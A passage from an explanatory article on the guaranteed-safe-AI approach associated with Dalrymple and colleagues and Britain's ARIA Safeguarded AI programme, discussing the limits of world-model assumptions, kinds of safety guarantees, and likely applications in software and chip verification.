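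The definition does not specify where the limits of that set come from. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that theory can give stronger assurance than testing. They note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a deeper understanding of engineering later cut the rate to below 0.4 per cent. A Lipschitz bound derived from known physics is also based on theory.

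Their objection to testing also applies to the world model. If developers check the model only against observations, they must assume that it remains accurate in situations nobody has observed. A proof about the AI's behaviour inside the model cannot remove that assumption. Physical theory can bound the error of a model of a bridge or a robot arm, but there is no comparable theory of how people will react to a new AI system.

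The definition also allows several kinds of guarantee. The four questions above apply to a formal proof or a sound upper limit on the probability of harm. An estimate that approaches the correct limit as computing power grows is weaker, because it may still be too low whenever the computation stops.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), rapid progress in general AI systems led the programme to plan to extend its mathematical tools instead of funding specialised AI systems that use them. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents could use to produce formally verified products. One of its research questions is how to widen the range of systems that engineers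 can model formally. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* names cybersecurity and microelectronics as likely first applications.

Model error is easier to handle in software and chip verification than in robotics. A program's code and a chip's logical design define most of the behaviour that a verifier has to check, so engineers do not need to infer it from scattered measurements. A manufactured chip can still differ from its design, and a proof about the design does not cover those differences.
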